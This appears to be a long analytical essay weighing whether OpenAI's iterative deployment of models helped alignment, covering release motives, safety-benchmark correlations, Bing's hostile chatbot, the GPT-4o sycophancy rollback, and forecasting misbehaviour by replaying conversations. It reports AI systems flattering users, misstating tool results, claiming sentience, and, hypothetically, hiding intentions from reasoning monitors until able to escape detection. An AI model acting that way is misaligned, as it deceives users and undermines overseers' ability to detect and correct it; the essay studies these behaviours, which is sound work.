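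OpenAI had called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test", meaning that people saw in it what they already believed about AI progress. Those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn, while others saw a danger. Mowshowitz replied that the main effects of ChatGPT had little to do with this question. It attracted enormous interest and investment to AI and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. Releasing a model can also help competitors copy it and encourage them to release their own models sooner. A release might therefore teach developers something useful while leaving them less time to apply it.

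He also doubted that people would keep control of AI simply because change was gradual. Companies will want to remove human supervisors who slow down the work, and competition will push them to do it quickly. Each decision may make sense to the company making it. Society could then adapt to every new model and still end up with very little control over what the models do.

Mowshowitz thought iterative deployment could work very well, but only if developers also used it to learn when to stop. OpenAI did say in 2024 that it would not deploy a model whose risk it rated "High" or "Critical" in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, unless safeguards reduced the risk to "Medium". But the company has to make that decision using evidence from before the release, and its argument for releasing models starts from the premise that such evidence is limited. A danger that only users can discover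 will not affect the rating until they already have the model.

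## Did the argument lead to the releases, or did money and competition?

Zvi Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI released models mainly for business reasons and that any benefit to safety was a coincidence. Even if he is right, releasing models might still make them safer, but the company's motive affects what it will do next. If OpenAI releases models to learn from them, it should stop once the danger outweighs the lessons. It will probably keep releasing them past that point if its motive is to earn money or keep up with competitors.

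There is evidence that OpenAI's safety researchers wanted capable models to study, but also that the company needed money and worried about its competitors. Its leaders may also have been used to launching products early. These explanations can all be true, and some of them better explain why OpenAI trained a model than why it released one.

### Why safety researchers wanted larger models

After the backflip experiments of 2017, Christiano wanted to try the same method, RLHF, on language. He hoped to finish in the first half of 2018, but an early prototype did not look promising enough to expand. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's safety team before he ran the GPT-2 and GPT-3 projects, and he later left to co-found Anthropic. In a conversation with his co-founders, he said that earlier models weren't smart enough for RLHF, and that this was "the whole reason for scaling these models up". Another co-founder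 added that the safety team studied scaling partly because good forecasts of AI progress might persuade people to take safety seriously.

They were speaking years later, and Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution. But Amodei said something similar at the time, telling the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". OpenAI ran the experiment that year, when Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on people's choices.

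Amodei had other reasons besides alignment research. He told Fortune (2023) that his group had believed more strongly than most of OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that they would need something besides scale. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, he said he pursued the work because he was confident that training a model to predict the next word had to succeed. According to Hao's book, he had come to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest route to AGI.

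GPT-3 was about 100 times the size of GPT-2, cost tens of millions of dollars and took 50–60% of OpenAI's computing power, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). Hao reports that some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable, but Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new supercomputer at once. OpenAI later argued that gradual progress makes AI safer, but one of its most safety-minded groups had pushed for a large jump in scale.

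Amodei planned to build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, to give OpenAI a longer lead over other developers. Safety research therefore helps explain why GPT-3 existed, but not why customers could use it by the summer of 2020. Amodei did not control that decision. He told Big Technology that release dates were among the things "that you control" only if you do more than train the models.

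### How much does money explain?

OpenAI began as a non-profit, but in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Hao describes how Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, doubted the deal. He was unimpressed by OpenAI's video-game programs and a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube, because he wanted an AI that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead. The model that safety researchers had wanted for their experiments had also helped raise money, and Microsoft then supplied the supercomputer for GPT-3.

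OpenAI stated a commercial motive for the GPT-3 API, giving funding as its first reason for selling access. The motive for releasing ChatGPT is harder to establish because ChatGPT was free at launch. A free service can still attract investors and future subscribers, but OpenAI did not need immediate income from ChatGPT the way it needed income from the API.

Money also connects the safety argument to the releases. If alignment researchers need the most capable models, someone has to pay for those models, and selling access is an obvious way to do it. Someone who cares only about safety could therefore start from Christiano's premise and decide to sell a commercial product. But this reasoning assumes that the research needs the largest models, which Christiano did not claim in 2016, and that nobody else is willing to pay. A government or a donor could fund the same research without releasing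 anything.

### The habits of a start-up

Before he ran OpenAI full-time, Sam Altman led Y Combinator, an investor that encourages new companies to launch early and improve their products by watching how people use them. Iterative deployment follows the same pattern. The resemblance is weak evidence about why OpenAI made any particular decision, because a careful safety researcher might also start small and learn from mistakes.

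There are a few hints about how people at OpenAI thought. Christiano believed that John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, simply wanted to make useful things. The founders of Anthropic recalled that after they had made GPT-3 at OpenAI, a colleague who had worked at the payments company Stripe asked whether they had heard of "trust and safety", the routine work of preventing people from abusing an online service. The colleague saw this work as practice for when the stakes would be much higher. If OpenAI had planned GPT-3 from the start as a way to learn about misuse, somebody would probably have raised trust and safety sooner.

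### A rival's chatbot

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*, Hao traced the crisis to the release of ChatGPT a year earlier, which had made the company's old disputes more consequential.

In The Atlantic that month, Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that rumours had spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders then told employees to launch one within weeks, using a model the company already had, and said the launch would show how people used AI and help with GPT-4. If this account is right, competition explains the timing better than the safety argument does. But the leaders told employees before the launch that they expected to learn from it, so they did not invent this reason for the public afterwards.

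The release of ChatGPT in 2022 could have been a response to a rival, but it also created much of the competition that followed. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Google declared a "code red" and later merged its two AI laboratories. Hao concluded that even in Silicon Valley, other companies did not put unlimited sums into larger models until ChatGPT showed that people wanted them.

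### Did alignment research make the models saleable?

Some people who worried about AI thought Christiano's alignment research on RLHF had done harm by helping to cause the race that made alignment urgent. They argued that RLHF had turned an awkward text predictor into a product, which attracted investment and brought dangerous AI closer.

He replied in January 2023 that RLHF had not mattered much to AI companies' profits at that point. Developers could get similar results by training a model to imitate good answers, and they would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, because companies would underestimate what their models could do and progress would be more abrupt when they found out. He added that researchers needed RLHF to work before they could study how it fails. Before 2017, most machine-learning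 researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems.

A critic answered that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, and because people had not noticed how good the underlying models had become. He thought they would have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out, even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

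Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept a figure of that size. He guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected more of the new money to go directly towards AGI. Christiano thought that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. These are informal guesses, and the difference depends largely on how soon someone else would have done the same thing. Hao's history of the other companies somewhat supports the critic on this point.

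Microsoft's Bing chatbot began behaving aggressively towards users in February 2023. The critic had heard that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as a sign that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unusable one. But that account of its training was a guess, and others thought Microsoft had just used poor training data. The InstructGPT results show that alignment training could make a model much more useful, but not that RLHF was the only way to do so.

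Christiano made two concessions that matter more than these estimates. He thought the best case against people like him was that they had helped train large language models at all, rather than that they had developed RLHF. He also admitted that he had badly misjudged how large models would need to be for the methods he hoped would follow RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He had expected these methods to begin to work with a medium-sized version of GPT-3, but they needed models about 100 times larger. Researchers could have worked on something else until those models existed.

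Christiano's view of learning from advanced systems had also moved closer to OpenAI's. In 2016 he argued that alignment was already nearly as tractable as it would be with a finished AGI. By 2023 he expected most effective safety work to happen once systems were much closer to being dangerous, because researchers could then observe serious reward hacking and deception. This is a reason to build such systems, or at least to have access to them, but it doesn't require releasing them, because researchers can observe deception in a laboratory. Christiano did not defend the launch of ChatGPT, and he said it was reasonable to think OpenAI's decision had been "really destructive".

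### Safety scores that rise with ability

If alignment work makes models more useful, a company can easily present a more useful model as a safer one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often ordinary gains in ability would raise scores on safety benchmarks.

They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, combined the 12 results into one ability score for each model. This single score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then compared how the models ranked on ability with how they ranked on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation:

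$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is $1 - 24/120$, or 80%. The correlation can range from −100% for exactly opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

Different tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, which gives a standard for comparison. In these results, a higher score always means a safer model:

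| What the test measures | Name of test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people prefer the model's answers | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Quality of conversation, as judged by another model | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
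| Not repeating the user's opinion back to them | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they studied closely tracked ability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as progress on safety. They criticised Google DeepMind for reporting part of a bias test as a safety result when it had a 77% correlation with ability. The test's creators had included that part only for comparison.

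The way researchers score a test can make a large difference. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model knows how sure it should be, is lower for better models. For a model that is right a fraction $a$ of the time and always states confidence $c$, it comes to

$$(a-c)^2 + a(1-a)$$

A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to its answers scores 0.24. If both figures are 90%, it scores 0.09. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the more capable one gets the better, lower score because of the second term. When Ren and colleagues used a measure based only on the first term, the correlation with ability among chat models fell from 95.5% to 20.1%.

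These results make some of OpenAI's evidence harder to interpret. OpenAI used reports from ChatGPT's users to improve GPT-4, which was more factual than GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 was also much more capable, so the gain alone doesn't show how much the reports contributed.

Ren and colleagues go further and call the theoretical study of alignment a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. Their correlations do not establish this, because comparing 26 different models cannot show what a training method does to any one of them, and a property can matter for safety even if more capable models tend to have more of it. The correlations are also not evidence of motive, since a company might report a misleading score in good faith. But the bottom of the table shows that some dangers grow with capability, so a company that releases a more capable model cannot assume it is safer overall.

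### Jan Leike leaves OpenAI

In 2022 Jan Leike helped write OpenAI's case that selling access to models improved alignment research. He resigned as the company's head of alignment in May 2024. He complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time.

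Leike had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had announced his own departure a couple of days earlier. The team worked on how to align AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, according to Lawfare, but Leike wrote that in recent months his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024) reported that the company defended its safety practices, and Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI.

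Lawfare inferred that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. This goes further than Leike's complaint about priorities and computing power, and he was on one side of an internal dispute. Still, he had made the argument for learning from products and led the research that was supposed to use the lessons. If that research lacked computing power while products had enough, releasing more models would tell OpenAI more about the models' faults, but its researchers would still lack the computing power to correct them.

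### The company that waited

Anthropic is a useful comparison because its founders had worked at OpenAI and shared many of its assumptions. Several of them had helped discover the "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in 2023, argued that safety research needs access to the most capable models. It also said that the company had trained a first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began offering Claude to outsiders once the gap with publicly available systems had narrowed.

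OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agreed that researchers needed advanced models, but in 2022 OpenAI opened a chatbot to the public while Anthropic, by its own account, kept its model private. Believing that safety research needs such models does not commit a company to releasing them. But Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to the public in July 2023 and built a business selling its models to other companies. Amodei told Big Technology that business customers gave Anthropic "a better incentive to develop the models as far as possible".

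Keeping Claude private may not have slowed the industry much. If Hao and Warzel are right about the rumours, an unreleased chatbot at Anthropic was enough to make OpenAI hurry. An OpenAI spokesperson told Big Technology in 2025 that the company's decisions on releases and funding had since become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". This could mean Anthropic came to accept OpenAI's reasoning, or that both companies had the same need for money.

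Anthropic also tried to decide in advance when it would stop. One of its founders recalled that in late 2022 he and Christiano discussed whether developers should cap the size of their models until they had solved certain safety problems. They replaced the single cap with a series of thresholds, each requiring new tests and stronger protections. Christiano worked out a version independently so that other companies would be more likely to adopt it, and Anthropic announced its own Responsible Scaling Policy within a month or two of his.

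Anthropic rewrote this policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Christiano had warned in 2016 that developers who skimped on restraints would gain an advantage over those who kept them. Anthropic's founders understood this danger well, but competition still changed what their company was willing to promise.

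### What would settle the question?

Internal records would be better evidence of why OpenAI released particular models than interviews and resignation posts, which can show what people remember or want others to believe. Messages from autumn 2022 would show whether OpenAI's leaders chose ChatGPT's launch date because of Anthropic, and whether anyone had written down what they hoped to learn. The agreement with Microsoft would show whether OpenAI had promised to deliver products by certain dates. Records of computing use would show how much of its promised 20% the Superalignment team received. The long memos Amodei wrote at OpenAI, including one that compared companies serving the market with companies serving the public, might show what each side believed before the split.

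The most informative records would be of decisions where safety and profit favored different choices. For example, OpenAI might have delayed a profitable model because it had not yet learned enough from the last one, or released an unprofitable model because it expected to learn a lot from it. A list of such cases, with the reasons OpenAI's leaders gave at the time, would be much stronger evidence than more blog posts about iterative deployment.

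## What have released models taught about alignment?

People have now used OpenAI's models for years, and there is some evidence of what developers learned from this. Some of it is about misuse, where a person has a harmful aim and the model helps. Some is about unwanted behaviour, where the model does something its developer did not intend. The arguments about a first critical try were about a system that works against its operators, for example by hiding a fault so that they will not correct it. A developer can learn a lot about misuse such as spam without learning anything about such a system. Releasing a model to everyone also added less to what developers knew if a laboratory or a small trial could have found the same fault.

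### People who misused GPT-3

OpenAI reported in March 2022 that it had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. It had designed its rules and monitoring mainly for dangers it expected, such as misleading political content and malware, but it also found medical spam and people using the model to act out racist fantasies. After its pilot study of longer texts, it changed its mind about disinformation and came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be a greater risk than long articles.

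These discoveries affected how OpenAI trained later models. Academic safety tests often didn't resemble the misuse it was seeing. Some used multiple-choice questions, whereas customers asked the model to write. OpenAI therefore built its own classifiers to detect hate speech, harassment and other prohibited content, and used them to remove that content from its training text. It had been less strict with GPT-3, which it originally considered an internal research project.

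Laboratory testers could easily have found out that GPT-3 would write a racist story or an advert for a fake cure, because they only had to ask it to. OpenAI needed real customers to find out how many people would want these things, but for most of this period a selected group of them was enough.

The post does not break down the hundreds of cases by kind of misuse, though OpenAI said it was looking for ways to publish such statistics. The post also has little to do with whether a model has the right aims, because GPT-3 was doing what its user wanted when it wrote spam for a spammer.

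### Bing's long conversations

The chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine did things that neither Microsoft nor most users wanted. Microsoft (2023) opened it to a limited group on 7 February and said it needed real-world feedback to improve its models. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*, the chatbot angrily ended conversations when people questioned its answers, claimed to be sentient and, in one case, pleaded for help.

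After a week of testing in more than 169 countries, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that problems arose in conversations of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suspected that long conversations confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Users gave 71% of the AI-written search answers a thumbs-up. Microsoft argued that it had to develop the product in public because "this can't be done solely in the lab".

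Microsoft then limited people to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It said few people would notice, because only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit was a quick and sensible fix, but it only kept people away from the situations in which the model behaved badly. Microsoft later added a setting for the chatbot's tone.

Five days after introducing the limits, Microsoft wrote that its internal testing would not typically find such long conversations. This is hard to accept as a reason for a public release, because a tester can ask 15 questions in an hour, and a program can ask them much faster. Microsoft also had relevant experience. Matsakis (2023) pointed out in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that in 2016 the company had withdrawn a Twitter chatbot within 24 hours because the bot had begun posting racist abuse.

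A limited trial of the Bing chatbot had already produced a warning. Fortune (2023) found a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, from a user in India whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". Another forum user thought Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative asked whether the complaint was about Bing.

Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, at first said that nobody had complained in a year of testing, but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The Star (2023), however, reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to prevent such replies. If that is right, the company knew about the problem and its remedy did not work well enough. On either account, Microsoft already had users who could find the fault. The February release added publicity,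 and Microsoft acted within days on behaviour a user had reported nearly three months earlier.

Microsoft said that the trial in India had used earlier models. The case therefore somewhat supports Christiano's view that problems carry over from one system to the next. It is weak evidence about systems that resist correction. The chatbot could write hostile sentences and told one user, "I do not learn or change from your feedback," but it could not stop Microsoft from shortening its conversations.

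### The update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it made the model too eager to please, which researchers call sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

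OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

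To see how this can happen, suppose that an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. These numbers are invented. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the total rewards are

$$\text{honest} = 1 - 0.6w \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.7 + 0.2w$$

Training favours the flattering reply once $w$ is above 0.375. Two changes that each raise $w$ by 0.2 would therefore do no harm separately, but together they would make training favour the flattering reply. OpenAI explained its own mistake similarly. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

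Before release, the company's automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation generally showed good results. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

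None of OpenAI's release tests for the update specifically measured sycophancy, although Ren and colleagues had used such a test the year before. OpenAI's managers had to choose between good test results and the vague unease of a few experts, and they released the update because users in the trial liked it. The company later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Neither post estimates how many people the update harmed.

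OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an extra trial with volunteers willing to give direct feedback. It also said it would announce even small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

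A laboratory could have found this fault, since OpenAI's own experts nearly did. The limited trial failed because it measured whether people liked the model, and people liked being flattered. Giving the update to more users would only have measured their approval more accurately. The robot-hand experiment of 2017 had the same weakness. A small trial in which people described what the model was doing might have worked better.

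OpenAI learned that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which made sycophancy more dangerous. This would have been hard to discover in a laboratory. But people were already asking the previous version for such advice, so OpenAI could have learned this without releasing the April update.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

These cases all depended on people noticing a problem after a release. A more direct test of whether deployment helps alignment is whether records of past conversations can predict how the next model will misbehave. OpenAI researchers described an early version of such a method in December 2025, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports a test of a later version on four GPT-5 models.

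Researchers took random messages from conversations with an older model, kept each conversation up to that message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about having finished a task. An automated audit also looked for problems that were not on the list. The researchers used the proportion of bad replies as their forecast of how often the new model would misbehave. Once it was in use, they ran the same checks on its real conversations.

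The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, API customers and conversations with attached files, so the results mainly concern ordinary chats.

They measured the error of a forecast as the larger of two rates divided by the smaller:

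$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}}, \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. OpenAI reported that this was the median error. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than others, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
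|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of using a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web-browsing tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The method predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became more than three times as common, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. The forecast for emotional reliance was wrong by a factor of three, which is worrying after the GPT-4o update because OpenAI already knew that people were turning to ChatGPT for personal advice.

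To find out why some forecasts were so poor, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. This should have reproduced its actual rates, but for some behaviours it did not, so the simulation must have differed from the real service. They estimated that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5. Most of the remaining error would come from changes in what people ask. This is encouraging if they are right that the simulation mostly needs better engineering.

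### How strong is this evidence?

The 92% success rate that OpenAI reported is based on 13 cases in which the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted whether the content would become more or less common in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was right in seven. In three of its six misses, the models had produced no extremist content on the test, so it could not predict any change. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the new method was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

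For GPT-5.4, they also compared the forecasts with a guess that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The new method did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average by the measure they had chosen in advance. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed a lot, but only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but before a release nobody knows which behaviours will change.

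The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. These did better on average than the existing test, but if the two methods were equally good, a lead at least that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. In April, after the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the results. For these, that probability was 0.6%, but it rose to 4.7% after they corrected mistakes in their analysis. They say this final result should not count as confirmation.

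The claim about finding new faults rests on one example. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit found it when they later simulated that release. OpenAI's summary says the method "helped surface novel forms of misalignment before release", but the paper's evidence is that the method would have done so if OpenAI had used it in time.

The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues calculated that the audit would probably have found any fault occurring in more than about one in 35,000 replies, assuming it catches every fault that appears at least ten times in the sample. A slightly rarer fault could still affect around 14,000 people a week on a service with 500 million users, even if each person received only one reply.

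The same data allow a rough check on whether lessons from one model make the next one safer. Thirteen of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour were more common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2. Some of the increases were tiny, and what people asked for may have changed. The rates also often varied more from week to week with the same model than between models. Other problems became rarer, including false claims to be working in the background. But calculator hacking became more common in the later model even though OpenAI had already found it in a released model and was measuring it.

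### What can outsiders check?

OpenAI made both the forecasts and the measurements from its own private records, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. People received free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for agreeing to share what they wrote. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

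The difference is surprisingly small, given that the public conversations were two or three years old. But WildChat contains mostly short chats, while people increasingly ask models to carry out long tasks with software tools. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that predictions from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with such tasks.

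Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that appeared in both comparisons, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's testing tool. Petri uses invented conversations, so this agreement suggests that a developer can rank models without records of real use. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledged that their judge might favour OpenAI's models, though a different OpenAI judge gave almost the same order. They also suspected that both methods might mostly be measuring common faults rather than the serious ones Petri was designed to find. Since they work at OpenAI, their study is not an independent check of the company's forecasts.

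Companies that build products on these models have begun to do something similar. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service software in simulated conversations before customers use it. Nubank can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes and has caught software that failed to use its tools properly. It still relies on observing real customers before it decides what to deploy. The tests mainly check whether the product works, so they add little evidence about alignment.

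### What would people have learned without the releases?

None of these cases had a control. A fair test would release one of two similar models to the public, give the other only to a limited group, and compare what the developers learned. The comparison with WildChat comes closest, because it shows how well a developer could forecast misbehaviour using only conversations that volunteers had agreed to share. OpenAI's own data gave better forecasts, but they were also much more recent, so it is impossible to tell how much of the advantage came from having released the previous models to the public.

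A developer can also collect such records from its own staff. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, by then a coding agent, to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. Letting an untested model act on live systems could have caused the harm they wanted to predict, so they had another model simulate the tools. Given the original code and records of past tool use, this model produced results that a third model could not reliably tell from real ones. They forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, a finding that did not require releasing either model to the public.

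The published record probably makes releases look more informative than they were. Developers choose which failures to describe, and a company that believes in learning from deployment has a reason to describe the ones it learned from. Users report only what they notice, so they complain about a rude chatbot but may give a thumbs-up to one that subtly flatters them. The record can also disappear. Willison (2023) drew attention to the Indian user's complaint about Bing and later noted that Microsoft's forum had gone offline, leaving only an archived copy.

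None of these models is known to have hidden a fault to avoid correction. Calculator hacking and false claims about tools come closest, because the model misleads people about what it has done. OpenAI can often detect this by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers. If a model learned to keep its real intentions out of that text, the same checks might record a low rate of misbehaviour both before and after release, and the forecast would appear correct.

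## Do lessons from weaker models hold for much stronger ones?

When OpenAI's researchers replayed old conversations with a new model, they were predicting the effect of one small step, such as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Rehearsal, which means doing safety work on a present system to prepare for a far more dangerous one, has to work across a much larger gap. Even if the two systems share the same techniques, a remedy for the weaker one may work only because that model cannot yet do something, such as recognise that people are testing it. Rehearsal therefore depends both on shared techniques and on progress towards dangerous systems in steps small enough for the lessons from each system to hold for the next.

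Christiano's 2016 essay did not assume gradual progress. He argued for it in 2018, and the people who disagreed with him then mostly still do.

### What counts as a slow takeoff?

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries and fast if it lasted minutes to days, but people had no clear way to tell when a takeoff had happened. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) instead calls takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

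An economy that doubles in four years has an annual growth rate of

$$2^{1/4} - 1 \approx 19\%$$

Suppose output starts at 100. In a slow takeoff, it might reach 200 after four years and 400 a year later. In a fast one, it might grow by 3% a year to about 113 over four years, then double to 225 in the fifth. Output also doubles over the last four years of the fast case, but they don't count because they include the one-year doubling. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still extremely fast by ordinary standards, since output growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. He thought the whole process would take only a few years.

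Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore thought that somebody would probably build a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI first, and that this version would already transform the economy. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a takeoff in which each advance adds a little ability and spreads to many users before developers add the next. OpenAI's later claim that progress is continuous relies on a similar picture, which *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends at length.

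The usual counterexample is the human brain. Chimpanzees have brains similar to ours but far less technology. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, whereas AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can. He therefore expected the usefulness of models to rise fairly steadily.

Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in 2021. He accepted that every powerful system would have a slightly weaker predecessor, but didn't think people could learn much from that. He pointed out that an hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, they had a pile of uranium that almost worked and produced very little power. He gave a similar example about deception. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing will probably get caught, so it has a reason to behave well, but it loses that reason once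 it can hide everything. Its behaviour would then change suddenly, even if its ability to hide things had improved smoothly.

This example shows why economic growth is an imperfect guide to whether lessons will transfer. Output could double smoothly while an alignment method stops working halfway through. It could also stay flat because regulators are slow to approve new products, even though AI is improving steadily in the laboratory. Another critic of the definition argued that people might lose control of AI well before growth speeds up. Still, in a slow takeoff people would have years of experience with systems already powerful enough to transform the economy, and they would presumably see many of those systems go wrong.

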